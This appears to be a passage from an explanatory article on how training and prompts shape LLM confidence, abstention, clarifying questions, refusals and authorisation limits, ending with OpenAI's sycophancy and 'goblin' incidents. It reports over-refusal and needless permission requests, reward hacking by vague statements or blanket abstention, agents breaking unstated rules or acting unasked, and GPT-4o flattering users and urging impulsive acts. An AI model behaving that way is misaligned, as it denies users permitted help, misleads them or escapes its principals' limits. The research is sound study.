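| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
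| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

o4-mini would rank slightly above GPT-5-thinking-mini on accuracy, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-thinking-mini was right 46% of the time when it answered, compared with 24% for o4-mini.

However, these are two separately trained models, which may also differ in what they know. A fairer test changes the objective within one model.

### Rewarding honest confidence

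One way is to have the model state its confidence and reward it for *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and how often its answers are right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did this with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the outcome a, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (q − a)²

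Lower scores are better. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. If the answer has a 60% chance of being right, its average score is 0.33 with a stated confidence of 90% and 0.24 with a stated confidence of 60%.

If the reward were the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues therefore gave the model 1 point for a right answer and subtracted the Brier score. A model that has a 60% chance of being right and states 60% confidence then averages 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36, while the certainly wrong answer gets 0. They prove that the average reward is always highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states its actual chance of being right. This doesn't hold for every scoring rule. With the logarithmic score, another common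 choice, the model in this example would average about −0.07, which is worse than the 0 it would get for the certainly wrong answer.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The table also shows results on six other datasets. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence.

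| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training with the usual reward made calibration worse on the other tasks. On HotpotQA, the trained model's calibration error was 0.37, the same as that of a model that always claims complete certainty and is right 63% of the time. Adding the Brier score to the reward corrected most of this overconfidence with little or no loss of accuracy.

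The calibration error of 0.03 makes the model look more self-aware than it is, though. A model that said "62% sure" about every answer would have almost no calibration error, but its confidence wouldn't help a user tell right answers from wrong ones. The trained model's Brier score was 0.21, only a little better than the roughly 0.24 that such a model would get. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the trained model was more confident in the right one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

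How researchers teach a model to express uncertainty also affects its calibration and accuracy. For one version trained on mathematics, Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples with discussions of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1. This version had the best calibration, but its accuracy on other tasks fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the extra step and 47.8% before any training. They suggest the fine-tuning made the model forget things. Without testing whether brief retraining or better prompts restore the accuracy, we can't tell whether the model lost the knowledge or only stopped using it.

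### Training a model to abstain

A model can also learn to say "I don't know" instead of stating a number. *TruthRL* (2025) explains why a two-way reward can't teach this. If wrong answers and abstentions both earn −1, the model has no incentive to abstain rather than answer wrongly. Giving abstentions 0 makes them score higher than wrong answers.

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 8B with a different reward. A response earned 1 point if nothing in it contradicted documents retrieved from the web, and 0 otherwise, so "I don't know" earned as much as a right answer. The reward did not encourage the model to attempt hard questions. Only the KL penalty, which discourages drift from the starting model, kept it from always abstaining.

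The experiments tested the model on PopQA, which asks about facts such as people's occupations, and GPQA, which has difficult science questions. The shares of right answers and the abstention rates before training can be inferred from the published figures.

| Result | PopQA, before | PopQA, after | GPQA, before | GPQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 20.4% | 18.0% | 48.8% | 44.2% |
| Wrong | 71.2% | 26.8% | 50.0% | 28.3% |
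| Abstained | 8.4% | 55.2% | 1.2% | 27.5% |
| Right when told to guess | 20.2% | 20.6% | 48.2% | 48.8% |

The last row is the best evidence for the weak form of the claim. The trained model withheld some right answers by default, but when told to guess, it did as well as it had before training. Training had therefore preserved the model's knowledge and changed only when the model used it. However, the model answered slightly fewer questions correctly in its default style, so the strong form of the claim is false.

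The model became more selective in longer answers too. The average number of claims in its biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Its average score on ten benchmarks, including mathematics and programming, rose from 61.6 to 62.2. But Chen and colleagues stopped training whenever the score on any of them fell by more than 10%, so their procedure ruled out large losses.

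Other versions of the training did more harm. When the model was rewarded for the share of its claims that a checker could verify, it learned to write true statements that were vague or irrelevant. Its score on AlpacaEval, where a model judge compares written responses, fell from 54.7 to 42.2. When the KL penalty was too weak, the model avoided errors by writing very short, uninformative answers.

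Training can also make a model abstain almost every time. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a reward of 0.05 for refusing led a model that searches for answers to refuse 99.9% of the time. *KARL* (2026) describes how this can happen. The training method samples several responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Early on, most attempts at hard questions are wrong, so abstaining usually scores above average. Once the model abstains in every sample, all the scores are equal and it stops learning. It might still be able to answer many of the questions it refuses.

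### Letting the user choose the threshold

A fixed reward trains a model to answer at one level of risk, but a quiz player and a doctor might want different levels. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating a confidence threshold in the prompt, which would let each user choose. However, an earlier attempt to train a model this way produced the same behaviour at every threshold.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure to how the training method scales rewards. The method subtracts the group's average reward, then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Suppose half the responses to a question are wrong and half abstain. A wrong answer loses 1 point with a threshold of 50% and 9 points with a threshold of 90%. But dividing by the standard deviation turns the scores into −1 for wrong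 answers and +1 for abstentions in both cases, so the model can't learn that mistakes are penalized more at the higher threshold.

He and colleagues removed this division. They also gradually reduced the size of the rewards at high thresholds during training, because very large penalties made training unstable. With the resulting 4-billion-parameter model, raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased abstention from about 19% to 49% of questions. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, below the 90% requested.

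With the threshold set to zero, so that the model should always answer, its accuracy was 57.4%, compared with 58.2% for a model trained only to be right. For a 30-billion-parameter version, the figures were 64.1% and 64.0%. Learning to abstain therefore reduced these models' ability to answer only slightly, if at all.

The method worked much less well on obscure facts. On SimpleQA Verified, the smaller model's accuracy on the questions it answered fell short of the requested level by 38 percentage points on average, almost as far as the ordinary model's. It abstained more, but it was bad at identifying the few questions it could answer correctly.

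The threshold method and Damani and colleagues' method are closely related. One could show the model's answer only to users whose threshold is below its stated confidence, and score the result by each user's threshold. Averaging these scores over all thresholds gives half of the reward based on the Brier score, as He and colleagues prove. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) extends this to averages that give some thresholds more weight, and proves that the resulting rewards belong to a class it calls non-hackable.

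### Asking for uncertainty in the prompt

Telling a model to admit when it is unsure seems to work less well than training it to do so. Chen and colleagues told the model in their test prompt to say "I don't know" when uncertain. Before training, the model did so on only about 8% of PopQA questions and 1% of GPQA questions, although it got most of the PopQA questions and half of the GPQA questions wrong.

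Damani and colleagues also tried their calibrated model's prompt on the model trained only for correct answers. The prompt asks for an analysis of uncertainty before the confidence score. On HotpotQA, it reduced that model's calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the calibrated model's error was 0.09 even when they told it to skip the analysis. On the other tasks, the prompt lowered the error of the model trained only for correct answers from 0.46 to 0.39, but its accuracy fell from 53.9% to 52.6%.

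Some instructions do make models abstain often. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), an instruction alone stopped GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from giving unsupported answers. But one of the paper's two tests consisted of 100 questions that the model should decline, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. A fair test of a cautious prompt also needs questions that the model can answer.

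*MetaFaith* (2025) describes a more detailed kind of prompt. It presents the model as highly aware of its own uncertainty and lists phrases with the probabilities they should express, such as about 92% for "almost certain", 69% for "probably" and 21% for "unlikely". The list defines each phrase, but the model still has to estimate its confidence to choose one.

### Whether hedging words mean anything

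Researchers can test whether a model's hedges reflect its uncertainty by asking it the same question many times. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) treats the share of answers that agree with a statement as the model's internal confidence in it. A judge then rates how decisively the statement is worded, and the score is one minus the gap between that rating and the model's confidence.

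For example, suppose a model gives someone's birth year as 1961, but 40% of its other answers contradict this, so its internal confidence is 0.6. Stating the year flatly has a decisiveness of 1 and scores 0.6. Adding "probably", which *MetaFaith* rates at a decisiveness of 0.69, raises the score to 0.91.

A model that never hedged could get a high average score, because models' answers are often consistent. The measure therefore gives equal weight to each level of confidence, which would lower that model's score to about 0.5. Leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, so their hedges give some information about how consistent their answers are, but often not much more than never hedging would.

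Even a perfect score would not mean that a model's wording matches its chance of error. A model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it every time, so stating it without hedging would match the model's internal confidence and still be wrong. Damani and colleagues' reward avoids this problem by comparing the model's confidence with whether its answer is correct, but it requires questions with known answers.

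*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) fine-tunes models to express their confidence in phrases chosen according to how people interpret them, placed either within the answer or at the end. According to *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), this improved the match between hedges and confidence. The 2026 paper also cites a 2025 finding that models were less likely to explain probabilities when a situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious. A person worried about a diagnosis might therefore get less information about the odds than someone who asks out of curiosity.

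*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that users in several languages trust overconfident models too much. Adding the same caution to every answer would be a poor remedy, because users couldn't tell which answers to check. Suppose an assistant is right 70% of the time and ends every answer with "I may be wrong". If it instead hedges on 40% of its answers, and is right half the time on those and 83% of the time on the rest, its overall accuracy is still 70%, but users know where checking is most worthwhile.

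### Results for recent models

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* is a benchmark of 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering. A model gains a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer and gets nothing for declining, and the total is scaled to run from −100 to 100. Answering therefore raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right.

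Scores have risen quickly. In *AA-Omniscience* (November 2025), Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8, and only two other models scored above zero. By April 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 33. In early September, GPT-6 Astra scored 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43.

The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. Combined with accuracy or the overall score, it can be used to calculate how often a model declines to answer. The table gives approximate shares calculated from Artificial Analysis' published scores and, for the first two models, from figures in *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks to harder business tests*.

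| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54% | 40% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43% | 33% | 24% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |

Fable 5.1 makes fewer mistakes than the older models mainly because it can answer more questions correctly. When it doesn't answer correctly, it still gives a wrong answer nearly three-quarters of the time. GPT-6 Astra scored one point higher overall even though Fable 5.1 got more questions right, so Astra must have given fewer wrong answers.

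A low hallucination rate is not enough either. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate in September, at 1%, because it almost always declines questions it can't answer correctly. The ranking also depends on the penalty. If each wrong answer lost three points, which corresponds to a threshold of 75%, Fable 5.1's answers would earn about −5 points per 100 questions, less than the zero a model would get by declining every question. A model told about the harsher penalty might decline more often, but results from He and colleagues suggest that it would first need training to use the threshold.

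## Experiments on acting at once or asking first

A model can be unsure about what a user wants as well as about the facts. When a request leaves out a detail, an assistant that can edit files or spend money has to guess it, look for it or ask the user. Developers can influence this choice with a few lines in the prompt or with training.

### Prompts for acting and for waiting

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* has two opposite passages that developers can paste into a system prompt. Under one, Claude should make changes by default. When a request is vague, it should go ahead with whatever action seems most likely to help, and look up missing details with its tools. Under the other, it should leave files alone "unless clearly instructed to make changes", and respond to ambiguous requests with research or recommendations. Neither instructs Claude to ask a question, so under the more cautious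 passage, Claude might respond to "clear out the old reports" by listing some candidates without asking which ones the user meant.

Without guidance, Opus 4.6 might delete files or post to outside services without checking. Anthropic suggests that it decide whether to ask first by considering whether the action can be undone. Claude may edit local files and run tests freely, but should "ask the user before proceeding" with anything destructive, hard to reverse or visible to other people.

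According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, this newer model occasionally drafts an email that nobody requested, and late in a long session it may ask for permission it doesn't need. One suggested instruction is to "Pause for the user only when the work genuinely requires them", meaning for irreversible actions, real changes of scope or information that only the user has. If nobody is watching the agent, a question stops the work, so Anthropic recommends telling it to go ahead with reversible actions that follow from the original request.

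OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* uses "eagerness" for both searching for information and acting without asking. The prompt for more eagerness includes "Do not ask the human to confirm or clarify assumptions". It instructs the model to choose the most reasonable assumption, proceed and write down what it assumed. The prompts for less eagerness mainly limit searching, in one case to two tool calls, and let the model answer "even if it might not be fully correct". A developer who lowers eagerness to make an agent more careful could therefore get one that acts on less information.

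OpenAI also recommends different thresholds for different tools. An agent should check with the user before making a payment or deleting a file even if it is only slightly uncertain, but before a search only if it is very uncertain. This follows from the act-or-ask formula, since a mistaken search does almost no harm.

Telling a model how a product works can also change whether it acts or asks first. In the code editor Cursor, GPT-5 sometimes interrupted long tasks to ask what to do next. Cursor's developers added to the prompt that users would see each finished edit as a proposal they could reject. They also told the model to make changes without asking whether to proceed. They report better performance on long tasks.

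### How much asking helps

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how much asking questions helps agents fix software issues. It used 500 real issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that checks each repair with tests. GPT-4o shortened the issues, removing details such as code snippets and error messages. Agents then worked from the full issue, the short one, or the short one with a simulated user who had the full text and could answer questions. In this last condition, the prompt required the agents to ask questions.

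All six models resolved significantly more short issues when they asked questions, with a relative gain of up to 74%, but none did as well as when given the full issue. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-issue score, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. Each model's weights were the same throughout, so a model that doesn't ask can perform well below its capability because it lacks information it could have asked for.

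Without instructions to interact, the models almost never asked questions. The researchers therefore gave agents either a full or a short issue and varied how strongly the prompt encouraged questions. The table shows how often each model asked about a full issue (needless) and how often it failed to ask about a short one (missed).

| Model | Neutral prompt: needless / missed | Moderate encouragement: needless / missed | Strong encouragement: needless / missed |
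|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% / 44% | 10% / 42% | 3% / 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% / 81% | 24% / 9% | 36% / 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% / 97% | 2% / 90% | 6% / 66% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 30% / 31% | 8% / 83% | 4% / 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% / 57% | 95% / 9% | 93% / 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |

Moderate encouragement to ask questions led Sonnet 3.5 to miss fewer necessary questions but ask more needless ones, as expected if the prompt only made it readier to ask. Strong encouragement reduced both errors in Sonnet 4, so it also helped the model tell complete issues from incomplete ones. Sonnet 4 was therefore better able to notice missing information than its behaviour under a neutral prompt suggested. Llama asked almost every time under moderate or strong encouragement, while DeepSeek asked less as the encouragement grew stronger.

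When required to ask questions, Qwen 3 Coder asked an average of 6.02 per issue and Sonnet 4 asked 4.03, but Qwen 3 Coder obtained only slightly more information by the researchers' measure. Sonnet 4 read the code first and asked about what it could not find there. DeepSeek often asked about implementation details that a user might not know. Sonnet 4's average number of steps rose from 65 to 75 when it asked questions.

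The simulated user answered patiently and immediately, so the experiment probably understates how much questions burden real people. The short issues were also vaguer than most real ones, which tend to include some technical details. *SWE-Clar* (2026) addresses this vagueness by basing its tasks on real freelance software jobs with incomplete client requests.

### What current agents do with incomplete requests

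These models date from 2024 and 2025, but newer agents also proceed without asking in most cases. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, two DeepSeek V4 models and GLM-5.3, each in four *harnesses*, the programs that supply a model with context and carry out its tool calls. Each of the 48 tasks had a complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context (such as which file to use) or the rules were ambiguous or missing. Three attempts at each combination made 20,160 runs.

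A run succeeded only if the agent completed the task and followed all the rules in the complete instructions, including any it had not seen. Agents could ask questions but got no replies. To estimate how much replies would have helped, the researchers replaced the result of every run in which the agent asked a question with the average result for the same model, harness and task with the complete instructions.

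| Instructions | Completed | Followed the rules | Succeeded | Estimated success with replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | not applicable |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Rules ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
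| Rules missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

When the rules were missing, agents finished as many tasks as before, but broke at least one rule every time they finished. This is a harsh standard, because nobody had told them the rules. Agents are also unlikely to ask about a missing prohibition because, unlike with a missing goal, they can keep working without noticing that anything is missing. The estimated gain of 3.2 points suggests that agents asked in roughly one in twenty of these runs.

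The estimates are optimistic because they assume that one question would recover everything the instructions left out. Even so, the estimated success rate when the goal is missing is less than half the rate with complete instructions.

The harness affected how often the same models asked questions. Across the six incomplete versions, agents asked in 26.6% of runs with the NullClaw harness and in 8.5–10.7% with the other three. NullClaw's success rate was 2.3 points lower than the Codex harness's, but it would have been an estimated 6.4 points higher if users had replied. A benchmark without user replies therefore penalises an agent for asking, even when asking is the right decision.

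Success with complete instructions did not predict success with incomplete ones. The two GPT-5.6 models ranked first and second of the five with complete instructions, but fourth and fifth on average when something was ambiguous or missing. Crediting the agents for their questions did not change that order. The 300-second time limit may have affected some of these results, particularly when agents spent a long time searching.

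### Why training on single replies discourages questions

A common way to train a chat model is to reward each reply separately. Suppose a user wants a program that splits a text file into words. A reply with complete code looks helpful, even if the code removes words the user wanted to keep. A reply that asks which words to keep scores zero on a code test because it contains no code. The question helps only later in the conversation, after the model has received its reward.

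Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, proposed calculating the reward from the rest of the conversation. For each possible reply, a second language model plays a user with a particular goal and continues the conversation for a few turns. The program then scores the whole conversation:

score = task result − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

The task result measures how well the final document, code or answer meets the user's goal. Each token that the user reads or writes adds a penalty of λ, and the total penalty is capped at 1. A model judge scores interactivity from 0 to 1. A reply's reward is its average score over the simulated conversations. The researchers used these rewards to choose better and worse replies for DPO, or to train the model directly with reinforcement learning.

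For example, let λ be 0.0002 and interactivity 0.5. If a model guesses an unclear detail correctly 40% of the time and the conversation takes 1,000 tokens, guessing earns on average

0.4 − 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7

If asking raises the success rate to 90% but takes 1,200 tokens, it earns

0.9 − 0.24 + 0.5 = 1.16

The model should ask when the request is unclear. When the request is already clear, answering at once also succeeds 90% of the time and earns 1.2, only 0.04 more than asking a 200-token question first. If a judge gave the question 0.1 more for interactivity, asking would become the better choice, even though the question is unnecessary.

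The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with low-rank adapters and tested it with GPT-4o mini simulating the user. They compared it with the original model, both with and without a prompt that encouraged it to ask questions. The trained version shown here used DPO on conversations generated during training.

| Version | Document similarity to target | Code that passed tests | Mathematics | Tokens per mathematics conversation |
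|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% | 3,400 |
| Prompted to ask | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 2,900 |
| Trained | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% | 2,370 |

The 18.5% improvement in task performance reported in the abstract is a relative gain over the prompted version. The absolute gains are 1.8 to 4 points, and the gain in mathematics could be due to chance because the dataset has only 200 mathematics problems. The evidence that looking ahead helps is stronger. When Wu and colleagues applied the same kinds of reward to the immediate reply alone, the model did worse at document writing than when they simulated later turns. Simulating two turns struck a good balance between benefit and computation.

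When 201 people wrote documents with an assistant in a study, the trained model increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time taken by 10.4% compared with the original. The prompted version took longer than either, and one participant complained that it asked the same questions "over and over". Another participant had to repeat information to the trained model, too.

The training also made the model ask more unnecessary questions. On a separate set of questions about short texts, it asked for clarification on 52.8% of ambiguous questions, up from 16.3%, but the share of clear questions it answered directly fell from 90.4% to 72.3%. If 10 of every 100 questions are ambiguous, the trained model would ask for clarification on about 5 of those 10 and about 25 of the 90 clear ones, while the original model would do so on about 2 and 9. Both models would ask roughly five unnecessary questions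 for every useful one, so the training made clarifying questions much more frequent but only slightly more likely to be needed.

These experiments don't show that asking improves a model's underlying ability at mathematics or programming. To test capability fairly, researchers would need to give the trained and original models complete instructions, tell both to answer at once, and compare their scores.

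### Refusing, answering in part and answering fully

A chat assistant faces a similar decision when a request might be harmful. Refusing a harmless request is called *over-refusal*. Like a needless question, it protects against a mistake the assistant wasn't going to make, and the user gains nothing by having to try again.

The same model, with the same knowledge, can answer a risky request fully, leave out the dangerous details, or refuse. Suppose a full answer is worth 1 if the user is innocent and does 20 units of harm if the user is malicious. A partial answer is worth 0.6 to an innocent user and does 1 unit of harm with a malicious one, and a refusal is worth 0. If 99% of people who send the request are innocent, a full answer is worth 0.79 on average and a partial one 0.58. If 90% are innocent, the full answer is worth −1.1 and the partial one 0.44. If only half are innocent, even the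 partial answer is worth −0.2, so the assistant should refuse.

An honest mistake can also be dangerous. Anthropic recommends a prompt for questions about a child's dose of an over-the-counter medicine. The prompt has Claude ask for the child's age and weight if the user gives neither, and take the dose from the product's label. If Claude can't search for the label, it withholds the dose, which is the riskiest part of the answer, and directs the user to the dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor.

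Measuring the balance between refusing and answering requires both harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. Suppose model A refuses 98% of the harmful requests and 30% of the harmless ones, while model B refuses 95% and 5%. A test with only harmful requests would favour A. But if 10 of every 10,000 real requests are harmful, A would refuse about 2,997 harmless requests and B about 500, while B would answer an average of 0.3 more harmful ones. Whether B is the better choice depends on how harmful those requests are. Partial answers need separate scores for usefulness and harm, because neither "refused" nor "complied" describes them.

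A test with only harmful requests can miss a large change in how often a model declines other requests. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the original models did, but the warm Llama models declined far fewer medical questions.

Some refusals come from separate classifiers rather than the model's own manner. Claude Fable 5 runs with classifiers that block certain requests about hacking and biology, and Anthropic warns that they may also block harmless work. Developers can have Claude Opus 4.8 answer the blocked requests. Users then get an older model's performance on them, although Fable 5's own capability has not changed.

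### The limit of what the user has authorised

How readily an agent asks before acting is a matter of style, and different users can reasonably want different settings. But the setting should affect only how the agent chooses among actions that its user has authorised. An agent that is 99.9% sure an accountant would approve a payment still needs the approval.

Anthropic's recommended prompt for agents that handle payments is stricter than its general advice to ask before risky actions. Under this prompt, Claude must not send money even if a person says they have approved it, and should prepare the request for someone else to release. Anthropic says the text "guides Claude and doesn't enforce anything", and recommends that a person approve every call to a tool that can move money, or that the agent not have such a tool.

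Such a rule can also keep Claude from doing permitted work. If the only payment tool holds each payment until a person approves it, Claude has to call the tool for that person to see the request, but the prompt tells Claude not to call it. Anthropic suggests adding a separate tool for queuing payments, and warns that the prompt can change how Claude handles ordinary tasks.

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, agents followed the rules in 98.7% of runs when the instructions were complete and in 46.6% when the rules were ambiguous. Stating limits clearly therefore prevents most violations, but a 1.3% violation rate would still be too high for an agent that can empty a bank account. A test of authorisation should report violations separately from completed tasks, because averaging the two would let extra completed tasks offset an unauthorised payment.

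## What happened in deployed products

Experiments usually try to change one thing at a time, often in a small open model, while developers of commercial assistants change many things at once for hundreds of millions of people. Outsiders learn the details only if the company publishes them. OpenAI has published detailed accounts of two style changes that went wrong. In the first, ChatGPT became sycophantic, and in the second, OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins.

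### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since adding the model to ChatGPT in May 2024. For each update, staff tested many small adjustments to the training separately, then combined them in one model. The training included reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether responses were correct, safe, consistent with the Model Spec and liked by users. OpenAI says these signals and "their relative weighting" shape the final behaviour, much as objective weights do in the tilting formula.

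The update that reached all users on 25 April 2025 added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses, along with changes to memory and fresher data. The ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable responses. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes this kind of sycophancy as exploiting the quirks of human evaluators instead of improving the responses.

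Each of the changes had looked beneficial on its own. The tilting formula shows how that can happen. Suppose the starting model gives candid and flattering replies equally often, and the candid reply earns 0.8 more reward. Three changes to the training each cut this lead by 0.3. With β = 0.1, any one of them leaves the trained model candid more than 99% of the time. All three together make the flattering reply earn 0.1 more than the candid one, so the model is candid only 27% of the time. A developer who tested the changes one by one would have seen almost no effect.

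OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It doesn't report training versions of the model with one change left out, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. The company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said more simply that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025) criticised that post as "relatively thin" and compared the longer, later one to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

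### Why the tests did not stop the update

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, programming, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests focused mostly on direct harms by malicious users. The small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product, seemed to like it.

Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test for it in its launch process. The company gave the good numbers more weight than the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

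The A/B test had a weakness that a larger sample would not have fixed. OpenAI lists thumbs ratings among the measurements it uses in such tests, and it had just added the same kind of rating to the training reward. If people tend to reward flattery, training on their ratings produces more of it, and a test that uses those ratings counts the flattery as an improvement. The ratings also come too early, since someone whose resignation letter ChatGPT calls brilliant may give a thumbs-up long before finding out whether resigning was a good idea.

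OpenAI watched the early results for two days after the rollout. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's account doesn't include the new prompt's wording or a measurement of its effect. If the prompt worked as described, some of the sycophancy was a default that an instruction could override, though the prompt didn't remove what the model had learned.

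In its *ChatGPT release notes* for 25 April, OpenAI promised better problem-solving in science and mathematics along with "subtle changes to the way it responds". Scores on technical tests could therefore have stayed the same or risen while the advice got worse. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly found that most of their warm models kept their benchmark scores but made more mistakes in conversation. However, OpenAI did not publish the test scores for GPT-4o, so the episode is good evidence of a change in default behaviour but very weak evidence about capability.

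Afterwards, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with personality, reliability or deception, even when A/B test results are good.

### How the goblins spread

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. No benchmark score had dropped, and OpenAI did not find the numbers especially alarming at the time.

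Mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. ChatGPT's Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so it used the word about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT did. The part of the Nerdy system prompt that OpenAI has published tells the model to be playful with language and to enjoy the strangeness of the world, but it doesn't mention any creatures.

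The prompt explained some of the habit but not why it kept growing. OpenAI used Codex, its programming agent, to compare responses generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same tasks that did not. One reward signal, designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, scored the responses with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. That figure doesn't show how much higher the scores were.

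The comparison was between responses to the same tasks, so a reward that favoured topics where goblins belong, such as fantasy games, can't explain the result. The reward may have favoured the responses with goblins because they were more playful in other ways, but training would have encouraged goblins either way.

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to responses written under the Nerdy prompt. But when it tracked the two words during training, their use rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. For example, if mentions per 10,000 responses rose from 100 to 200 with the prompt, they might have risen from 1 to almost 2 without it. A habit learned under one prompt can spread to others because a network uses the same weights for every prompt. It can still seem limited to one setting if it is much more common there.

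The habit also spread through later training data. OpenAI sometimes uses responses from one stage of training as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If some of those responses mention goblins, the next model learns to mention them too, even if nobody rewards it any more. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and it identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as related tics. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Mentions of goblins and gremlins rose again with GPT-5.5, even though OpenAI never offered Nerdy with that model.

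This is unusually direct evidence that a trained style can carry over from one setting to another, because OpenAI tracked the same training run with and without the prompt. Something else in the run could still have encouraged mentions of creatures under both conditions. A second run without the Nerdy reward would test this, but OpenAI doesn't report one, and outsiders don't have the data to repeat the analysis. Finding the words in GPT-5.5's training examples also doesn't establish how much of that model's habit came from those examples.

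Mentions of goblins are mostly harmless and easy to count. A slight increase in a model's tendency to agree with users would matter more and be much harder to notice. If the reward for a friendly personality favoured agreement, that tendency could spread by the same two routes to people who had never chosen the personality.

### Retraining the model or telling it to stop

OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins and gremlins less often. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured mentions of creatures and filtered out examples containing the words. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction about goblins to the developer prompt in Codex.

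An instruction like this can take effect at once, but it covers only the product that uses it and leaves the habit in the weights. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the lines about goblins, for users who want the model to keep mentioning such creatures. Changing the rewards and the data has no effect until the next model, but it addresses the cause in every product.

Filtering can also remove good examples. A developer who drops every example containing "troll" or "pigeon" also loses sensible answers about online abuse and birds. OpenAI explains why it used both fixes, but it doesn't say how many examples it removed or give figures for how often goblins appeared after each fix, so we can't tell from its account which worked better.

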